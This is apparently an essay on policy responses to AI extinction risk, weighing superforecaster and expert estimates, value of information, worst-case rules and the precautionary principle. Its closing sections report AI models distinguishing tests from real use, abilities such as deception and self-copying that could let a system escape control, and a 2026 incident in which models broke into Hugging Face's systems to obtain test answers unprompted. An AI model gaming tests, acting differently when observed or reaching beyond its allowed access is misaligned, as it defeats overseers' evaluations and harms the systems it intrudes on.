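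The case for a long delay or a ban depends much more on the risk estimate. Suppose, with invented figures, that a long delay to advanced AI would remove a tenth of the extinction risk but also postpone new medicines, leading to 500,000 American deaths. In expectation, the lower extinction risk would save 129,000 American lives on the superforecasters' estimate, 365,000 on the geometric pool, 575,000 on the arithmetic pool and about a million on the experts' estimate. The delay would therefore save more lives than it loses on the arithmetic pool but not on the geometric pool. As with the $600 billion programme, the decision would depend on the choice of average, although here the comparison doesn't require a dollar value for a life.

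The medical benefits of AI are speculative too, but they could be large. Jones reports an earlier finding that fairly large extinction risks can be worth taking if AI also lowers ordinary mortality. A ban in one country might reduce the risk only slightly if companies elsewhere continued the same research.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development. They also distrust cost-benefit calculations of extinction risk, because when billions of lives are at stake, even a 1% risk can seem to justify stopping AI.

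Their advice protects well against acting on an exaggerated forecast, but less well against acting on one that is too low. One reader replied that governments should also make sure their policies would help if the risk is high. The experts' figure implies 10.2 million expected American deaths from AI extinction. If monitoring and testing removed a hundredth of that risk, they would save 102,000 lives in expectation but leave 99% of the risk in place. A government might learn from incident reports that it needed stronger measures, but it would still need the legal powers and the time to use them.

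The advice could also exclude measures that are worth their cost on both groups' estimates. If the $100 billion programme only reduced extinction risk, it would waste money if the risk were negligible, so Narayanan and Kapoor would reject it. But at $13 million per life and without discounting, it is worth $168 billion even on the superforecasters' estimate. An official who wants policies that suit every estimate therefore has to decide whether the range starts at 0.38%, the superforecasters' median, or at zero, the answer six of them gave.

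## Is unresolved disagreement itself a reason for precaution?

The superforecasters and the AI experts may never agree about the risk of AI extinction. Some people think this alone is a reason for governments to play safe. Their argument has three premises:

1. A credible group puts the risk above the level that a state would tolerate.
2. Nobody will settle the dispute before the harm could become irreversible.
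3. The government can afford a precaution that would reduce the risk.

The government should therefore take that precaution now.

### Do the premises hold?

No government has said how much extinction risk from AI it would tolerate. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) suggests commercial aviation as a yardstick. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. Price treats this as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could threaten the whole species. Under that limit, the disagreement between the two groups wouldn't matter, because even the superforecasters' 0.38% is 38,000 times as high.

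But this compares the risk from one flight with the risk over the rest of the century. Someone who flew every day from 2022 to 2100 would face about a 0.3% risk of a serious accident, not far below the superforecasters' 0.38%. Extinction is much worse than a plane crash, so a stricter limit is reasonable, but how strict it should be is a value judgement. The disagreement affects the first premise only if the government's limit lies between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%.

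Price also argues that the burden of proof should depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Emergency rooms treat many people who aren't having heart attacks so that they miss very few who are. Criminal courts let some guilty people go so that they convict very few innocent ones. Overlooking a real extinction risk would be far worse than a false alarm, so Price thinks people who want to dismiss the risk need the stronger evidence. This is a good reason to investigate the risk but a weaker reason to impose expensive restrictions, because a false alarm would then do more harm.

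The second premise is plausible for the next few years. In the 2023 follow-up to the tournament, learning the answer to one of the most informative questions for 2030 would have closed only about 5% of the gap on average. But the harm may also be far off. In 2022 the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2030 at 0.02%, and nearly two-thirds of the 3% total risk they estimated was for the years after 2050. Both groups have since come to expect powerful AI sooner.

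The point of no return could also come long before anyone dies. Growiec and Prettner expect an AI takeover of important decisions to be irreversible, because AI's abilities would keep growing faster than people's. They conclude that developers must give such a system the right goals on the first critical attempt. If they are right, there is less time to act than the extinction dates suggest.

Whether the third premise holds depends on the precaution. Before the *Challenger* launch, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rocket seals, recommended waiting for warmer weather. Price recounts that a NASA manager asked whether they wanted to launch "next April", and Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers. Even a delay until April would have been far less harmful than the deaths of the seven crew members. Nobody knows how long AI developers would have to wait before it was safe to proceed,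 or whether waiting would make AI safer.

### Counting the disagreement once

Suppose a government is considering the $600 billion programme from the previous section, which would remove one hundredth of the extinction risk. The programme loses $432 billion if the superforecasters are right and gains $726 billion if the experts are right. With equal odds on each group, the average gain is

½ × (−$432 billion) + ½ × $726 billion = $147 billion

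If everyone had agreed on 1.69%, the average gain would also be $147 billion. So for a one-off choice based on expected value, disagreement between the groups gives an official no further reason for precaution once the estimates have been averaged arithmetically. Including the experts' estimate has already raised the figure from the superforecasters' 0.38% to 1.69%, so adding a safety margin because the groups disagree would count the experts' concern twice.

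An official who started from the geometric pool and finds 1.07% too low should switch to the arithmetic pool, not add an arbitrary margin.

### What it is worth to find out who is right

Disagreement matters more if the government can learn something before it commits. The table shows the programme's net benefit in billions of dollars, assuming that one of the two groups is right and that each is equally likely to be.

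| Government's choice | Superforecasters right | Experts right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the programme | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Start it now | −432 | 726 | 147 |
| Find out for free who is right, then decide | 0 | 726 | 363 |
| Spend $50 billion of the cost on a first stage, find out who is right, then decide | −50 | 726 | 338 |

Perfect information is worth $216 billion more than acting now, because half the time it would let the government avoid a $432 billion loss. If the groups had agreed, there would be no such loss to avoid. But wide disagreement doesn't always make information valuable. The $100 billion version of the programme passes on both groups' estimates and a $2 trillion version fails on both, so learning which group was right wouldn't change either decision.

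Real research is less reliable. A study that identified the right group 80% of the time would be worth about $100 billion, but one that was right less than 63% of the time would be worth nothing for this decision, because the government would do best to start the programme whatever the result. Even 63% may be too much to expect, given how little the 2023 participants thought they would learn by 2030. Still, research is cheap compared with the programme, and even a 1% chance of finding out for certain who is right would be worth about $2 billion.

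Waiting for an answer is less attractive if the programme works less well when it starts late. Suppose the delay halves the share of risk that the programme removes. If the experts are right, the programme is then worth only $63 billion, so waiting is worth about $31 billion on average, compared with $147 billion for starting now. Even if waiting would bring perfect information, the government should start immediately if the delay would reduce the programme's effect by more than about a third. The case for acting now therefore depends heavily on how much better early measures work than late ones, which the two groups' extinction estimates don't measure.

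The $50 billion first stage in the table avoids much of this problem if it keeps the full programme possible. It could pay for testing laboratories, trained inspectors and emergency legal powers. Companies can also keep their options open by postponing the release of an open-weight model, one whose inner parameters anyone can download, while they test it further. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can't recall such a model once it is released. Delays aren't completely reversible either, since some patients may die waiting for a treatment that AI would have helped to discover.

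### Planning for the worst case

Many people dislike not knowing the odds, a tendency called ambiguity aversion. The economist Daniel Ellsberg illustrated this with two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and another with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. People often prefer to bet on the urn with known contents, whichever colour wins. Lohn argues that uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes mostly from ignorance rather than randomness, which makes it more like the second urn.

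In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for people who feel this way. They consider every probability they can't rule out, calculate each policy's expected value under each one, and judge the policy by its lowest result:

value of a policy = lowest expected value over the set of probabilities

They then choose the policy with the highest value.

If the set of probabilities runs from 0.38% to 3%, the worst case is 3% with or without the $600 billion programme. The expected loss from extinction is $132.6 trillion without the programme. With it, the expected loss is about $131.9 trillion, including the programme's cost, so the government should start the programme. Here the worst-case rule has the same effect as deferring to the experts, because the decision would not change even if the superforecasters lowered their estimate to zero.

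Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule compares whole outcomes, including the losses from extinction, so it favours the programme. A finance ministry could easily misapply the rule by looking only at the programme's net benefit. The worst result would then be a loss of $432 billion, compared with zero for doing nothing, and the ministry would reject the programme.

A less pessimistic rule also considers the best case:

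value of a policy = α × lowest expected value + (1 − α) × highest expected value

α runs from 0 to 1, and α = 1 gives the worst-case rule. For the $600 billion programme, applying the rule with a given α is equivalent to using a probability of α × 3% + (1 − α) × 0.38%. The programme passes if α is above about 0.37, which is also the threshold for the experts' weight in an arithmetic pool.

But α represents a dislike of ambiguity, not a belief that the experts are right. Suppose an official gives the experts a 25% chance of being right, as Clancy does, but sets α at 50%. The official would approve the programme even though, by their own beliefs, it loses about $143 billion on average. Some decision theorists would accept that loss to protect against relying on the wrong probabilities, while others would call it a mistake. Officials who use such a rule should publish α separately from the weights,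 so the public can see how much of the decision reflects evidence and how much caution.

Pessimism can also count against a precaution. In the previous section's invented example, a long delay to advanced AI removed a tenth of the extinction risk but caused 500,000 American deaths by postponing medicines. On the experts' estimate, the expected number of American deaths is 10.2 million without the delay and about 9.7 million with it, so the worst-case rule favours the delay. Now suppose postponing medicines could cause anywhere from 100,000 to 2 million deaths, and nobody knows how many. The worst case with the delay then rises to about 11.2 million deaths, so the rule favours going ahead with AI.

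### What the precautionary principle requires

The best-known statement of the precautionary principle is in the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. It says that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage, a "lack of full scientific certainty" doesn't justify delaying cost-effective measures. Applied to AI, this would stop a minister from rejecting a safety programme merely because the experts hadn't proved their 3% estimate of extinction risk. It wouldn't require the minister to adopt the programme, because someone would still have to show that it was cost-effective.

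Other versions of the precautionary principle require more, but can be very vague. Carter and Peterson criticise a European Union description that refers to a rapid response to a "possible danger", because a decision rule needs to state when action is mandatory. Almost any new technology is a possible danger, so the phrase doesn't identify which cases require action.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower version in 2006. It tells people to choose the policy with the best worst case, but only under four conditions:

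- They have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about what they could gain beyond the worst-case result that the cautious policy guarantees.
- The other policies could have unacceptable outcomes.
- Those outcomes are realistic.

Extinction is clearly unacceptable, but the other conditions are harder to apply to AI. If neither 0.38% nor 3% is reliable, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, the condition about probabilities is met. Their argument would then make precaution easier to defend on Gardiner's terms, although they oppose restrictions. The condition about gains is the most doubtful, because most governments couldn't ignore a cure for cancer or a large rise in poor people's incomes. Cheap safety tests might satisfy it, because governments would give up very little by requiring them, but a long ban probably wouldn't.

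*There is no core to precaution* disputes Gardiner's claim that one principle can capture people's intuitions about caution. It uses examples from navigation, where people take many precautions that nobody can rank from weak to strong. Governments could likewise apply different levels of caution to different uses of AI. For example, they could demand strong evidence of safety before letting AI control nuclear weapons while allowing it to help with drug research.

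The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raises the more basic objection that precautions create risks too. A rule against taking any serious risk would forbid both the new technology and the restrictions on it. Sunstein thinks the rule seems to offer guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others.

For AI, the overlooked danger could be the loss of better medicine and faster growth. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports that more than 3 million researchers use protein structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold. It also reports that radiologists have used AI to detect breast cancer earlier, and that AI agents in automated chemistry laboratories have found new materials more than ten times as fast. Some of these benefits came from specialised systems, so limiting the most powerful general-purpose models wouldn't necessarily prevent similar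 benefits. But nobody knows which future discoveries would depend on those models.

One reply to Sunstein is that people can still enjoy a delayed benefit later, while extinction is permanent. That is a good reason to give extinction extra weight, especially for anyone who cares about future generations, but patients who die during the delay never receive the benefit. Sunstein has also supported a narrower principle for catastrophic and irreversible harms, so his objection is strongest against precautions adopted without considering the harm they cause.

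The philosopher Daniel Steel answers the objection with two requirements. The principle must be applied consistently, so the standard of evidence that justifies a precaution must not also rule it out. The precaution should also be efficient, so a government should choose the cheaper of two measures that meet the same standard. Suppose a government must act on any disaster to which a credible group gives at least a 0.1% chance. Human extinction from AI qualifies, but so might a pandemic that only AI-designed vaccines could stop. If both qualify, the government would have to both delay AI and not delay it. Incident reporting and tests before release would avoid this contradiction if they barely slowed work on vaccines.

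### How credible must an alarmed group be?

Under the worst-case rule, one group with a very high estimate could determine policy for everyone. If the set of probabilities included the tournament's highest individual estimate, about 92%, removing one hundredth of the risk would be worth about $41 trillion, more than the annual GDP of the United States. The rule would also give groups that wanted action a strong incentive to exaggerate their estimates.

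Arithmetic pooling limits this influence but doesn't remove it. Suppose a third group puts the risk at 50%. If an official gives that group a 1% chance of being right and divides the rest equally between the superforecasters and the AI experts, the pooled estimate rises from 1.69% to 2.17%. To keep the increase below 0.1 percentage points, the official would have to give the third group less than about a 0.2% chance.

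Price discusses an extreme form of this problem called Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of an enormous harm can justify almost anything. Price responds by relying on the expertise of the people raising the concern and noting that their probabilities of AI disaster are far from tiny. The 3% is indeed far from tiny, but relying on expertise alone rules out few estimates, because some AI researchers support almost any figure from near zero to near certainty.

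The philosopher Henry Shue argued that a government should act on a threat of massive loss, even without a precise probability, if people understand the mechanism well, the conditions for it are accumulating, and the precaution isn't excessively expensive. For AI, there is some evidence that the conditions are accumulating. Bengio and colleagues list abilities that an AI system might need to escape human control, such as deception, long-term planning and copying itself, and report early signs of several of them in laboratory tests. It is much less clear how a system that had escaped control would then kill nearly everyone, and superforecasters and experts disagree most about this step.

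A government could also require a minimum level of support before acting, such as a quarter of a broad panel whose members it chose before asking for their estimates. In the tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction risk at 12% or more, so this test would easily trigger precaution if the limit were 1%. The test would prevent one alarmed person from triggering action, but whoever chose the panel would still have considerable power over the result. It could also lead the government to disregard a small group that had noticed a danger before anyone else, as the Thiokol engineers had.

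A safer rule would require more support for more expensive measures. An informed minority that can clearly explain how AI could cause extinction might be enough to justify an investigation, while a long delay to AI would need a much stronger case. This rule would also give people less reason to exaggerate, because an alarming estimate alone would lead only to an investigation.

### When the reasoning behind a low estimate is wrong

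A very low estimate can also be misleading. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a scientific report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is only the chance if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

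Flaws of this kind are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Some errors are too small or too well hidden to lead to a retraction. In 1954, the designers of an American nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out an important reaction.

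The paper's main examples are particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. One safety analysis put the risk from a collider at Brookhaven below 2 in a billion a year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error in each would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found one. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would have survived to observe its destruction. Their corrected calculation still put the risk below one in a trillion a year, so a flawed argument for safety doesn't mean that the danger is real.

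Courts could face the same difficulty. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a black hole created by the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. A judge who can't check the physics can still ask whether anyone should be that confident in the argument.

The superforecasters' 0.38% estimate is much less vulnerable. If their reasoning had a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed and the risk in that case was 3%, their estimate would barely change. A 10% chance of a flaw would raise it to 0.64%. The correction matters more for their 0.0001% estimate of extinction by 2030, and most for people who answered zero. A 1% chance that the superforecasters' reasoning was wrong and the experts' 0.02% was right would triple the 2030 estimate.

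Even these corrections may count the same doubt twice. A probability in a scientific report comes from a particular argument, but a forecaster's answer is supposed to include doubts about their own reasoning. A superforecaster who thought 0.1% was most likely might have answered 0.38% to allow for being wrong. An official should ask whether the forecaster already made this allowance before adjusting the number.

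Ord and colleagues acknowledge that the possibility of error should lower an extremely high probability just as it raises an extremely low one. For example, someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 99.99% should lower it to about 90% if they think their argument has a 10% chance of being flawed and the risk would be low if it were.

The experts' 3% is not extreme, so if they are wrong, the true risk could be higher or lower. But doubt can't lower 3% by as large a factor as it can raise one in a billion. Suppose the experts' argument has a 90% chance of being flawed, and the risk is zero if it is. The remaining 10% still gives a risk of 0.3%, which is close to the superforecasters' estimate. To get far below 0.3%, a sceptic must be more than 90% sure that the experts are wrong, and equally sure that no other argument for danger is right.

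Independent arguments can make a low estimate more reliable. A safety study of the Large Hadron Collider gave three reasons why black holes wouldn't destroy the Earth, so that if one failed, another would still hold. People who give low estimates of AI extinction risk also have several reasons, including slow technological change, government action after smaller disasters, and survivors in remote places. If each reason had an independent 20% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be only 0.8%. But an AI system far more capable than people expected could make all three fail, so the real chance could be much higher.

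Some critics worry that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to do that, so not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world. They add that even if there is a 90% chance that their own method is wrong, the one-in-a-billion estimate should rise to about one in 10 million.

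### Acting on incomplete evidence

The *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI changes quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The February 2026 edition makes no policy recommendations.

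Rules based on computing power show how early action can go wrong. Some governments apply stricter requirements to AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can now improve a model by using more computing power when it answers questions, so a training threshold may miss some of the systems that matter. Governments that write such thresholds into law should make them easy to revise.

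Bengio and colleagues discuss loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. Some experts think this could lead to extinction, while others find such outcomes implausible. Bengio and colleagues describe the likelihood as uncertain and the severity as potentially extreme, without averaging these views. They warn that managing the risk may require substantial preparation despite the uncertainty. This supports early investment in tests and safeguards but doesn't determine how much to spend.

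China, the European Union and the United States have started introducing measures that produce more evidence, such as safety evaluations, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The argument from learning supports these measures because they cost little compared with a ban and could improve later decisions. But their value will fall if AI systems behave well only during tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a reassuring test result may be weaker evidence of low risk than it used to be.

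New evidence has emerged since that edition. According to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, OpenAI models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, in July 2026. The models were looking for answers to a cybersecurity test, and nobody had told them to break in. In September, Yoshua Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together that summer in a real system, not just in a laboratory. Bengio chairs the international report and co-chairs the UN panel, so their warnings are not fully independent.

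The UN panel counts a situation as loss of control if people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system, which is a lower bar than the February report's. The breach is good evidence for stricter limits on what AI agents can access during tests. It is much weaker evidence for choosing between the 0.38% and 3% estimates of extinction risk, because people did eventually stop the attack, and forecasters can still disagree about how big a step it is from stealing test answers to causing human extinction.
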